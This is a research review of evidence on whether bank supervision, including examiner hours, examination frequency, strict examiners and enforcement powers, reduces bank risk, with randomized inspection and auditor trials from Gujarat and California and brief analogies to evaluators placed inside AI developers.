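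Hirtle and colleagues expected such a company to receive more attention in St. Louis. Senior supervisors can follow only a handful of banks closely, and they choose the largest in their own district. They may also fear that the failure of a big local bank would damage the regional economy. Time sheets from 2006 to 2014 showed that the largest banks in each district did receive more attention, with two to three times the hours that the researchers would have predicted from the banks' size, complexity, financial condition and supervisory rating.

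The researchers then matched each of the five largest holding companies in every district, and any others nearly as big as the fifth, with two similar companies elsewhere that did not rank near the top of their own districts. They paired companies that were about equally likely to rank near the top, as estimated from characteristics including size, number of subsidiaries, mix of business, type of charter and share of local deposits. The comparison covers 1991 to 2014.

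The study excludes the very largest banks because no bank of their size ranks low in any district. The largest bank included had just under $100 billion in assets. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about the giant banks with large resident teams.

The table gives averages for the two groups. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ, so a small value suggests a real difference.

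| Measure | Largest in district | Matched banks | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-performing loans, % of loans | 1.43 | 1.90 | 0.08 |
| Volatility of return on assets, percentage points | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Reserves for loan losses, % of loans | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.70 |
| Capital, % of risk-weighted assets | 11.8 | 12.1 | 0.38 |
| Return on assets, % | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Growth in assets over the next year, % | 11.0 | 10.7 | 0.77 |

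The banks that received more attention had about a quarter fewer non-performing loans (loans on which the borrower is far behind or the bank no longer expects full interest). Their profits were also about 40% less volatile. They set aside as much for losses as the other banks did, even though fewer of their loans went bad, which suggests more cautious accounting. They scored about a third higher on *z*, a measure of distance from failure, because their returns were steadier rather than because they held more capital.

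The result for volatility is more robust than the result for non-performing loans. When Hirtle and colleagues allowed for differences between districts in each quarter, profits and share prices at the top-ranked banks were still clearly less volatile. But the gap in non-performing loans shrank to about 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Most of the benefit appeared in bad times. In ordinary periods, the closely supervised banks' non-performing loans were only about 0.1 points lower. In industry downturns, the gap grew to about 0.8 points, with the largest increase in commercial property lending. Consumer loans showed no difference, perhaps because lenders approve them largely by credit score, so an examiner's judgment adds less. *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (2020), published on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, concludes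 that it is useful to judge a supervisory programme over a complete business cycle. A study of only a few calm years might have found almost no benefit.

They estimate that 20% more examiner hours lowers the volatility of a bank's earnings by 9 to 10%. The bank would have to raise its ratio of capital to assets by roughly 1.5 to 2 percentage points to get the same protection. But hours are only a rough measure of attention, and it is impossible to tell from the records whether the examiners used them well.

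The researchers found no clear reduction in profits or growth, but the estimates don't rule one out. After the adjustment for districts, the top-ranked banks grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly. That difference could be chance, but the margin of error also allows for one as large as 2 points. An early account, Liberty Street Economics' *How Does Supervision Affect Banks?* (2016), reported lower stock returns at the top-ranked banks, in proportion to their lower risk, which means shareholders gave up some return in exchange for safety. In the later version, Hirtle and colleagues compared each stock with others exposed to similar market risks and found no meaningful difference in returns.

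The main threat to the study is that a bank ranked first in St. Louis may differ from one ranked tenth in New York in ways unrelated to examiners. A dominant local bank might attract better managers, or be more careful because it has a more valuable business to lose. Hirtle and colleagues therefore matched banks on local market share. They also repeated the analysis with banks matched on recent profits, growth and market value, and got similar results. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out every such difference.

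There was little sign that the top-ranked banks had moved risk out of sight. They had, however, promised customers slightly more credit that the customers had not yet used. Such promises can drain a bank's cash if many customers draw on them at once.

It is less clear how the extra hours worked. Hirtle and colleagues suspect that examiners strengthen a bank's own risk managers, which would be the advice route. Income from fees and trading, as well as from loans, was steadier at the top-ranked banks, which points to better management throughout the bank. But these banks were no more likely to have a chief risk officer or a board risk committee, at least according to a text search of their shareholder documents. They also did not receive more enforcement actions or worse ratings. The extra hours could still have worked through deterrence, because a bank that expects examiners to notice a problem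 may fix it before examiners have to act. They probably did not work through investors, who could not see the time sheets.

All these banks already had examiners, so the study concerns the effect of adding more, which may leave fewer examiner hours for other banks. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) used Federal Reserve work hours to estimate a model of how the agency divides its staff among banks. They also found that supervision lowers risk. But after 2008 the Federal Reserve shifted hours towards larger banks, and they estimate that this raised average risk across all banks. If qualified AI evaluators are similarly scarce, putting more of them inside one developer could leave another with too few.

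### Examinations every 12 or 18 months

By law, healthy, well-rated banks below a certain size can go 18 months between examinations, while larger banks must be examined every 12 months. *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2013) compares banks just above and just below the size limit, which should be very similar except that examiners visit the larger ones more often.

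Other things might also change at a given size, such as another rule taking effect. Rezende and Wu could allow for this because Congress and the agencies raised the limit in steps, from $100 million in assets to $250 million and then, in 2006, to $500 million. A well-rated bank with $300 million in assets faced annual examinations in 2005 and qualified for the longer interval a year later. If some other feature of banks that size explained the study's results, it should have been present in both years.

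Crossing the limit changed the average interval between examinations by about 100 days. For the period from 1994 to 2012, Rezende and Wu estimated that shortening the interval by that much

- lowered non-performing loans by 0.64 percentage points of total loans, from an average of about 1%;
- lowered the loans that banks wrote off by 0.09 points and the provisions they made for losses by 0.16, each from an average of about 0.4%;
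- raised the return on shareholders' equity by 1.68 points, from an average of about 12%.

The margin between what banks earned on loans and what they paid for funds did not change. Profits apparently rose because banks lost less on bad loans. This result goes further than that of Hirtle and colleagues, who found no drop in profits but no clear gain either.

The effect on non-performing loans is surprisingly large for an examination that comes about three months sooner, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact figure. Banks also know where the limit is, so a manager who dislikes examinations could keep the bank just below it. If such managers also run riskier banks, the comparison would overstate the effect of examinations. Emmons (2012), of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, objected in *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"* that the title of an earlier draft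 was too broad. The study covers small US community banks, and Emmons saw no general evidence in it about large banks or other countries.

Of the four routes, advice fits these results best, because losses fell and profits did not. Rezende and Wu also describe examiners explaining a bank's weaknesses to its managers and board and suggesting fixes. Deterrence may contribute, since more frequent visits raise the chance of detection. If examinations only forced banks to admit bad loans, reported losses should have risen with more frequent examinations, but they fell. The banks in the study were healthy and already had regular visits, so this too is evidence about extra supervision.

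Distance may matter as well as frequency. Kandrac and Schlusche cite research by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela on the opening and closing of supervisors' field offices, which found that banks farther from their supervisor had more debt and were more likely to fail. Hirtle and colleagues cite two studies, including this one, in which banks took more risk and earned less after nearby supervisory offices closed. None of these studies compares examiners based inside a bank with examiners based in a nearby office.

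### Inspections that made banks admit bad loans

European researchers can look more closely at how an inspection changes a bank's decisions because they can follow individual loans. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2022) studies Portugal after its government took a rescue loan from the International Monetary Fund and European institutions in 2011. Portuguese banks were still lending to "zombie" firms, which had no realistic prospect of recovery. A bank may do this to help the firm keep up payments on its old loans, so that the bank doesn't have to record a loss.

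As part of the rescue programme, the Portuguese central bank organized special inspections of the eight largest banking groups, which held about 80% of the banking system's assets. One in 2012 covered construction and property loans, and another in 2013 covered nearly all business lending. In total, 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors spent 153,000 hours on the work, and Bonfim and colleagues put the cost at perhaps €10 million. The inspectors went through credit files one by one and could question the borrowers. In 2012 they reviewed €39 billion in loans to 2,856 firms and concluded that the banks needed another €861 million in provisions. In 2013 they reviewed €53 billion in loans and asked for a further €1.1 billion in provisions.

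The inspectors did not tell the banks to stop lending to any particular firm, so the banks themselves chose how to change their lending. Bonfim and colleagues compared inspected banks with uninspected banks that lent to the same firm, zombie firms with healthy ones, and lending before and after each inspection. After an inspection, a bank became about 4 percentage points less likely to refinance a zombie firm, a drop of about a fifth. Within a year, zombie firms that borrowed from inspected banks were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to default. In industries where the inspections covered a larger share of lending, more new firms appeared and average productivity rose.

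Bonfim and colleagues also found that after the 2012 inspection, banks cut zombie lending only in the inspected industries. If the inspectors had frightened the banks into behaving better in general, the banks should have cut it in every industry. This supports the other explanation, that the inspectors forced banks to recognize their losses. Once a bank had booked a loss, it had no reason to keep the borrower in business. By contrast, research that Bonfim and colleagues cite found that stricter capital requirements in Portugal had failed to curb zombie lending, because they gave banks more reason to hide losses.

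The test is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems, because the inspections were largely a surprise. A bank that does not expect inspectors to return has little reason to fix problems in the loans they skipped. A resident examiner might deter more, because they will still be there next month and can look anywhere. Still, the result suggests that if AI evaluators can examine only part of a developer's work, the rest may not change.

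The central bank chose the eight groups by size, and Portugal was in a crisis, so something else could have changed large banks' lending at the same time. But most such changes would have affected their zombie borrowers in all industries, or their healthy borrowers too. All eight groups already had a regular supervisor, so Bonfim and colleagues measured the effect of an extra inspection, though one far more intrusive than the banks were used to.

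Italian authorities chose banks by a nearly random process and inspected them without warning. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, found that inspected banks then reclassified more of their loans as non-performing. They conclude that banks tend to misreport losses and keep weak borrowers going until they are inspected. Lending fell temporarily. When it recovered, more of it went to productive firms, according to Bonfim and colleagues.

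The banks were chosen almost at random, so the inspected ones should not have been in worse condition to begin with, which removes the most obvious confounder. The Italian study also supports the idea that inspections force banks to recognize bad loans, and it measures the effect of an extra inspection at banks that already had a supervisor. But the rise in bad loans shows that banks became more honest about risks they had already taken. The evidence that they then took less risk comes from their later lending.

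These findings seem to conflict with those of Rezende and Wu, who found that reported losses fall when examiners come more often, but timing may explain the difference. A surprise inspection uncovers losses that have built up over years, whereas a bank that expects examiners every twelve months has less chance to accumulate them. The fall in Italian lending, though temporary, suggests that supervision sometimes has greater drawbacks than the American studies imply.

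Many of these researchers worked for bank supervisors. Kandrac and Schlusche were at the Federal Reserve Board, as were Rezende and Wu, and Hirtle and colleagues were at the New York Fed. Passalacqua and colleagues state that three of the four of them worked at the Bank of Italy, which supervises Italian banks. These jobs help explain how the researchers obtained confidential examination records and time sheets, but their employers would also prefer to hear that supervision works. This concern applies least to Kandrac and Schlusche, because they studied a different agency, which Congress abolished in 1989.

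Supervisors may not always need to be inside a bank to get results like those in Italy and Portugal. In *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik studied actions that Brazil's central bank took after its monitoring software detected problems. Afterwards, the banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and tightened credit to less creditworthy firms. Software can detect such problems because banks regularly report on their loans in a standard form. AI developers file nothing so detailed about their models, so an overseer has more need to inspect on site.

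## Studies of stricter supervisors and stronger legal powers

Examiners with the same access to a bank may differ in how strictly they judge it and in how much power they have to make it change. In the deterrence formula, a stricter examiner raises *a*, the chance that someone acts on a problem, while stronger legal powers raise *S*, the cost to the bank. Embedded evaluators can be strict but have no legal powers, so it would help to know how much of the effect of bank supervision depends on strictness and how much on legal powers. Simple comparisons are misleading here too, because a bank partly chooses its supervisor when it chooses a charter.

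### Federal and state examiners at the same bank

State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and Congress passed a law in 1994 to spare them double examinations. Since then, federal and state examiners have taken turns examining the well-rated banks, usually alternating every 12 or 18 months, and both use the CAMELS scale. Because the turns follow a schedule, a bank should be in no worse condition when the federal examiners come than when the state examiners do. Any consistent difference in the ratings must therefore come from the examiners.

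*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the rotation to compare federal and state examiners' ratings of the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. They issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners issued 55% of upgrades, so the average rating worsened after a federal examination and partly recovered after a state one. The gap appeared in all six components of the rating and was widest for management, which leaves examiners the most room for judgment.

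When federal examiners took their turn, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital. Their profits fell, mainly because they set aside more for losses and had higher running costs, but their lending growth did not slow. The changes were small, at 3 to 5% of a bank's usual variation for each extra quarter under federal examiners. Some began up to six months before those examiners arrived. Agarwal and colleagues call this window dressing, but deterrence would produce the same pattern, since a bank that expects a tough examiner has reason to act early. As in Italy, the extra bad loans may only reflect more honest reporting, but the extra capital suggests that the banks became safer.

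When the rotation began, many banks went from having federal examiners at every examination to having them at every other one. These banks then received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital than similar banks outside the rotation. This is what one would expect if seeing the stricter federal examiners less often weakened supervision.

The ratings alone can't show whether federal examiners were too harsh or state examiners too lenient. Agarwal and colleagues think the states were too lenient. If the past gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider, the bank was about 40% more likely to fall later to a rating of 4 or 5. States with wider gaps also had more bank failures, but this comparison is weak because local unemployment explained more of the states' leniency than any other factor in the study, and a bad local economy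 also causes banks to fail. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were more lenient too. The study found no sign that examiners were lenient in the hope of getting a job at a bank.

An earlier version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012), attributed some of the leniency to regulatory capture. In a letter to the researchers, the state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), called this insulting and said they had offered no evidence for it. According to CSBS, federal and state examiners discuss their findings constantly and often examine banks together, so nobody can attribute the rating from a joint examination to one agency. It also rejected the assumption that the harsher rating must be correct.

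In the 2013 version, Agarwal and colleagues thank the association for its feedback and no longer blame capture. They also report that their results hold without the larger banks that the FDIC and the states examine jointly. Coordination should narrow the gap between the agencies, so it can't easily explain why one exists. The objection about harshness is more difficult to answer, and two of the four researchers worked in 2012 for the Federal Reserve, one of the agencies they found to be tougher. Still, the rotation keeps the bank and the rating scale the same, so it is good evidence that the choice of examiner matters. The choice of organization to send into an AI developer may matter in the same way.

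### Strict examiners in the 2008 crisis

The rotation also let researchers test the effect of strictness when many banks are in trouble. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) studied about 3,600 state-chartered banks, most of them small, after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Banks last examined by state examiners before the failure were due for a federal examination next, as losses were mounting, while banks last examined by federal examiners could expect the more lenient state examiners.

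Federal agencies also step in at troubled banks out of turn, so Correia and colleagues relied on the schedule rather than on who actually came. In its simplest form, their estimate is

effect = (*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) / (*D*₁ − *D*₀)

where *Y*₁ is the average outcome, such as the failure rate, at banks due for a federal examination, and *Y*₀ is the average at the other banks. *D*₁ and *D*₀ are the shares of each group that really had a federal examination within 18 months of Lehman's failure. Suppose 90% of the first group had one and 50% of the second, and the first group failed 1.2 percentage points more often. The effect of a federal examination would then be 1.2 / 0.4, or 3 points. The method assumes that the schedule affected banks only through their examiners. That is plausible, because the two groups had similar ratings, size, profits and capital before the crisis.

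The table gives the main results, which cover the period from mid-2008 to the end of 2013.

| Outcome | Effect of strict supervision | Average |
|---|---|---|
| CAMELS rating | 0.22 worse | 2.05 |
| Chance of a public enforcement action | +5.7 points | 18% |
| Provisions for losses, % of loans | +0.24 | 0.91 |
| Chance of paying no dividend | +3.2 points | 11% |
| Reported capital, % of assets | −0.31 | 9.1 |
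| Chance of failure | +3.2 points | 3.4% |
| Days from Lehman's failure to the bank's own (failed banks only) | −432 | 962 |
| Cost to the deposit insurance fund, % of the failed bank's assets | −9.2 | 22 |
| Growth in loans | −5.8 points | 14% |

Strict examiners made banks recognise more losses. These banks also cut their dividends by a total of 1.4% of their pre-crisis assets. Keeping that money should have raised their capital, but they reported slightly less capital than other banks. Correia and colleagues conclude that the leniently supervised banks were overstating their capital. The dividend cuts are the clearest change in behaviour, because a bank that pays a dividend shortly before it fails is in effect giving its owners money that the deposit insurer will have to replace.

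Stricter supervision led to more failures in 2008 because the bad loans were already on the books, and strict examiners closed banks that lenient ones would have left open. The effect was about twice as large at banks more exposed to the fall in house prices. Thrifts in the Dallas study instead failed more often after they lost their supervisors, because they had used their freedom to take new risks. The 2008 results are therefore mainly evidence of what supervisors do once risks have gone wrong, and weak evidence on whether strictness stops banks from taking them. Correia and colleagues compare a supervisor of failing banks to a city's restaurant inspector, who can close an unsafe kitchen but can't rescue a bad business.

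Strict supervision apparently reduced the insurance fund's loss per failure. A failing bank that closes sooner has less time to gamble, although Correia and colleagues attribute at most about a third of the saving to speed. Strict examiners may also have closed banks that were in better shape to begin with. The estimate is based on only 116 failures, and the saving could be due to chance. Strict supervision also caused so many more failures that the fund may not have saved money overall. If the failed banks were of similar size, the estimates imply that by the end of 2013 the fund had paid out more on strictly supervised banks than on an equal number of leniently supervised ones.

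These effects come from extra supervisory attention as well as harsher judgment. A bank that did badly in an early federal examination usually left the rotation and received more attention for years. By the end of 2013, strict supervision had added half an examination per bank to an average of 4.6.

Supervisors' legal powers also depended on what examiners could find. Only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 first faced prompt corrective action, the measures the law requires once capital falls below set levels. One likely reason is that many banks' reported capital stayed above the lowest of those levels until shortly before they failed.

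Examiners can change this by making a bank correct its accounts. Just after an examination, banks were much more likely to revise accounts they had already filed, and more so if the examination was federal. At banks that failed, capital fell by about 9 percentage points of assets over the five years before failure, and about 4 of those points appeared only in the revised accounts. An agency with the same powers but no access to the loan files would often have had to wait longer to use them.

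### New supervisors for the thrifts

Each turn in the rotation lasts about a year, which gives a bank little time to rebuild its management. A longer test began when Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had overseen thrifts since 1989. The OTS had a reputation for leniency, and two of its thrifts, Washington Mutual and IndyMac, were among the largest bank failures in US history. On 21 July 2011, its 708 remaining thrifts moved to new supervisors regardless of their condition, 649 to the OCC and 59 to the FDIC.

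*The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2022) compared these thrifts with commercial banks, which kept their supervisors. After the change, the thrifts' bad loans, provisions and write-offs rose by 20 to 30% of their usual levels, because the new supervisors were stricter about what counted as a loss. Formal orders became more frequent and required improvements that the OTS had not required of the same thrifts, such as better information about borrowers, closer monitoring of collateral and changes to how the thrift rated its loans. Among thrifts with listed shares, the yearly chance that an executive director left rose by about 4 percentage points, compared with a usual rate of about 8%.

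The OCC took on 674 OTS employees and trained them in its own procedures, so some of the stricter examiners were probably former OTS examiners. If they did become stricter, an examiner's strictness must depend a good deal on the agency they work for.

Thrifts under this pressure increased their small-business lending by about 10% (9% in the estimate that Granja and Leuz prefer) relative to commercial banks in the same county and year. Thrifts with above-average capital accounted for the increase, while those with less capital cut back. The increase was also larger at thrifts where more directors changed, an executive left, or managers began to use formal models of credit risk. Granja and Leuz infer that the new supervisors made thrifts better at judging borrowers. This fits the idea that supervision works through advice, although the thrifts had little power to refuse it.

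Another possible explanation is that OCC examiners, who knew business lending better than mortgages, pushed thrifts towards the kind of bank they were used to. The increase occurred mainly in areas where the local OCC office oversaw banks with many more business loans than the thrifts had. But it did not shrink much when Granja and Leuz allowed for each thrift's mortgage lending, so this probably explains only part of it. The thrifts don't seem to have lent recklessly. Their bad business loans jumped after the change, when the new supervisors began to apply stricter standards, but from 2015 such loans were about as common at thrifts as at commercial banks.

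The study does not show that strict supervision increased lending overall. Business loans made up only about 3% of the average thrift's assets, compared with about 40% for home mortgages, and the thrifts reduced their mortgage lending after the change. Most thrifts had survived the crisis with enough capital to absorb the losses that the new supervisors made them recognize. The evidence on management covers only thrifts with listed shares, and those that changed their managers may have differed from the rest in other ways.

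### Formal orders and penalties

Other researchers have looked directly at what banks do after supervisors use their legal powers against them. Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas (2013), in *Enforcement actions and bank behavior*, analysed 3,688 formal actions that US supervisors took between 2000 and 2010. They followed each bank's accounts for a year before and a year after the action, and sorted the actions by the reason for them:

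- Actions over capital, liquidity or bad loans tended to come late. The banks then held fewer risky assets, but their profits became more volatile and their risk of insolvency rose.
- Actions over internal controls and risk management came earlier. They stopped risky assets from growing further and did no visible harm to the bank.
- Actions against individual directors, managers and other people connected with the bank had no clear effect.

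The published version, *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior*, is more favourable. Punished banks reduced their risky assets and bad loans but did not increase their capital. Early action helped more than late action, and the effects were weaker after the financial crisis.

The two versions may differ because the effect is hard to isolate. Supervisors usually punish banks that are already deteriorating, and these banks may get worse whatever the supervisor does, or shrink because they are running out of money. Orders about internal controls may seem to work better only because they went to healthier banks. These studies have no equivalent of the rotation that would let them separate the effect of an order from the trouble that led to it.

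Formal orders are public, so they can also affect banks through the reactions of outsiders. Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas (2019), in *Supervisory enforcement actions and bank deposits*, found that deposits at punished banks fell by 8.5% in the following year. Uninsured deposits fell by 14.5%, as one would expect if those depositors were worried. Insured deposits also fell, by 7.4%, even though their owners had little to fear, so the banks were probably also choosing to shrink.

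Penalties may also affect banks that were not punished. Caiazza, Cotugno and colleagues (2018), in *The spillover effect of enforcement actions on bank risk-taking*, found that unpunished banks similar to the punished ones also reduced their problem loans. This supports the view that penalties deter other banks. It also means that comparing punished and unpunished banks will understate the penalties' effect.

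Formal orders are a small part of the pressure supervisors apply. *Supervisory Discipline and Bank Capital Management* (Fissel, Jacewitz and colleagues, 2018) points out that informal actions are much more numerous and that earlier studies left them out.

### Comparisons between countries

Supervisors' powers vary more between countries than between US agencies. James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine surveyed bank regulators in more than 100 countries and found no good evidence that stronger legal powers for supervisors made banks more stable or more efficient. Countries did better when their rules made banks disclose accurate information and gave private investors reason to monitor them. The economists warned that officials with broad powers may use them to help political allies or favoured borrowers.

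Barth, Caprio and Levine's survey mostly recorded what the law allowed supervisors to do. *Supervisory Effectiveness and Bank Risk* (Delis and Staikouras, 2011) counted what supervisors actually did in 17 countries between 1998 and 2008. Where supervisors imposed more sanctions, banks took less risk. The relationship between on-site audits and risk was an upside-down U. When audits were rare, more of them went with higher risk, but above a certain number, further audits went with lower risk. Perhaps supervisors who make few visits go mainly to banks already in trouble, whereas frequent visits can prevent trouble. The result on sanctions need not contradict Barth, Caprio and Levine, because a supervisor may have strong powers and seldom use them.

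Country comparisons are much weaker evidence than the rotation. A country may have given its supervisors strong powers because its banks kept failing, which would make the powers look useless or harmful. Countries also differ in their courts, politics and economies, and there are too few countries for researchers to control for every difference. Delis and colleagues also criticize many of the measures, because some describe the law rather than its enforcement and others rely on subjective questionnaire answers. National totals of sanctions are limited too, because they don't show which banks were sanctioned.

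The US studies are therefore a better guide to how a strict supervisor changes an individual bank. But they compare agencies within one legal system, so they can't rule out the kind of abuse that Barth, Caprio and Levine feared in other countries.

### The dispute over costs

Critics of strict supervision worry most that it reduces lending. The studies' findings on this differ, and much of the difference may be due to how much capital the banks had. Agarwal and colleagues found no change in loan growth in a mostly calm period. The former OTS thrifts with plenty of capital lent more to small businesses, while those with little lent less. In the crisis, when capital was scarce, strictly supervised banks' loans grew 5.8 percentage points less than other banks' loans, and their branch networks ended up about 3% smaller. A bank that has to admit losses and can't raise more capital will probably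 cut its lending.

The fall in lending was not all harmful, because some of the loans would have kept hopeless borrowers going, as in Portugal. Correia and colleagues accept this but doubt that it explains the whole reduction. Strictly supervised banks also cut their business loans, which had defaulted less often than property loans, so sound borrowers probably lost credit too. The gap in lending had apparently closed by the end of 2018, but the margin of error is about 6 points in either direction, so much of the gap could have remained.

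Lost lending can also harm the local economy. *The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions* (Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues, 2014) examines severe enforcement actions against banks that operated in a single local market. In the affected counties, incomes grew more slowly, the number of business establishments fell and unemployment rose. The harm was temporary, and the study links it to a fall in bank lending.

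Leniency also does harm, such as when insolvent banks go on making bad loans, though that harm may take longer to appear. Correia and colleagues argue that strict supervision limits this damage, but they think some temporary forbearance can be worthwhile in a crisis because it keeps banks lending. They do not claim to know whether US supervisors are too strict or too lenient overall.

Strict supervision probably does the least harm before a crisis, while banks can still absorb losses without cutting their lending. The experience of the well-capitalized thrifts suggests this, as does the finding that early enforcement works better than late enforcement. But banks also look healthy in those years, and politicians are most likely to object then, as they did to the 2006 guidance on commercial property.

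## Randomized trials of inspections and audits outside banking

Nobody has run a randomized trial of bank supervision, though the nearly random Italian inspections came closest. In other industries, regulators have sometimes let a lottery decide which firms an inspector visits or who audits them. The two groups in a lottery differ only by chance at the start, so researchers need fewer assumptions to explain a later difference.

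These studies also help separate the effects of more frequent inspection from the effects of whatever made supervisors worry about a firm. In banking the two usually change together, because supervisors decide which banks are worrying and visit those banks more often. US banks also don't hire their own examiners, so bank studies can't show what happens when a firm picks and pays its inspector.

### Extra inspections of polluting plants

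The Indian state of Gujarat has strict limits on industrial pollution but some of the country's most polluted rivers. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report a trial they ran with the state's environmental regulator to test whether more inspections would make factories cleaner. The regulator can close a plant, cut off its utilities or make it install new equipment, but it has too few qualified inspectors for all the plants that break the rules.

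The trial covered 960 highly polluting plants, according to a summary with the same title by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomized trials. A lottery picked 481 of them for extra visits. Each of these plants was certain to be inspected in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of inspection in each later quarter, which averages about three inspections a year. The other 479 stayed under the usual system, in which officials chose which plants to visit.

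The inspection rate roughly doubled, but the plants complied only slightly more often. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the lottery sent inspectors to the wrong plants. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the officials' own visits.

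The trial alone can't prove this explanation, because it added visits and removed the officials' choice of target at the same time. To separate the two effects, the researchers modeled a regulator that has a rough idea of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where they should reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities and then simulated other ways of choosing plants. Inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

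A hypothetical example shows how officials could do so well with the poor information the researchers found they had. Suppose a visit to one of the dirtiest 10% of plants prevents ten tonnes of pollution and a visit to any other plant prevents one. A hundred random visits would prevent 190 tonnes on average. If officials chose one of the dirtiest plants for just half of their hundred visits, they would prevent 550 tonnes.

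The threefold figure comes from a simulation, so it is less reliable than the weak effect of the extra visits, which the researchers measured directly. It is still a good argument for letting examiners follow their suspicions. The trial concerned which plants to inspect, but the same reasoning applies to choosing what to examine inside one firm. It also supports Tarullo's complaint about examiners who work through a checklist.

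### Random inspections of dangerous workplaces

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, got much better results from random inspections. Between 1996 and 2006, it randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not selected. All belonged to single-site firms with at least ten employees.

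Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26% (Levine 2012, congressional testimony). The decline appeared to last for at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. About 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. The table shows the effects on the firms' growth.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
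|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that inspections eliminated many jobs. Its evidence on sales is much weaker, because sales could have fallen by as much as 8% without the researchers detecting it.

Levine and his co-authors measured injuries by counting claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, because an inspection doesn't change employers' reasons for recording those claims. Employers also keep their own injury logs, but inspectors often find gaps in them and insist on better records, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace is no more dangerous. After the federal safety agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very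 large manufacturers reported more than doubled. Bank researchers face the same problem because they mostly have to use the loan losses that banks themselves report.

Despite its title, the study is closer to a natural experiment than to a randomized trial. The Department of Labor rated its causal evidence as moderate. Cal/OSHA drew the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew from, so they had to find comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip workplaces on their list, and a few of those may have ended up in the comparison group. These flaws probably didn't matter much, since the two groups had similar injury levels and trends before the inspections.

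Random visits probably worked better in California than in Gujarat partly because inspections were rarer there. The California comparison firms had gone at least two years without an inspection when the researchers chose them, whereas the Gujarat regulator already visited most of the plants it was most concerned about. What happened to the thrifts that lost their supervisors in 1983 also suggests that having some oversight matters more than adding to it.

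Another reason may be who bears the cost of the harm. Injuries cost employers money. Levine estimates that one inspection saves an employer and its insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, assuming that each dollar of claims comes with another two to five dollars of indirect costs, such as lost production. That range comes from a survey of business executives. A manager who learns of a cheap way to prevent injuries therefore has a reason to adopt it even without a threat. A factory that cleans its waste water pays for the treatment, but people downstream get most of the benefit, so advice alone is unlikely to be enough. Most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would also fall on outsiders, so the factory is the better comparison for AI developers.

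### Who picks and pays the auditor

The Gujarat researchers ran another trial at about the same time, on auditors rather than government inspectors. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. No audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

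*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied a system in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. It found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a real audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

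The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. At 233 of them, chosen by lottery, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that did not depend on the findings.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
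- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, engineers also repeated measurements at some of these plants, which showed how honestly auditors had reported under the old system.

| Measure | Plant hires the auditor | Auditor assigned and re-checked |
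|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of the same pollutant just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants over the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers reported 59%. The auditors had apparently invented readings that would look legal without looking too good. The new system did not end this, since the assigned auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the engineers did.

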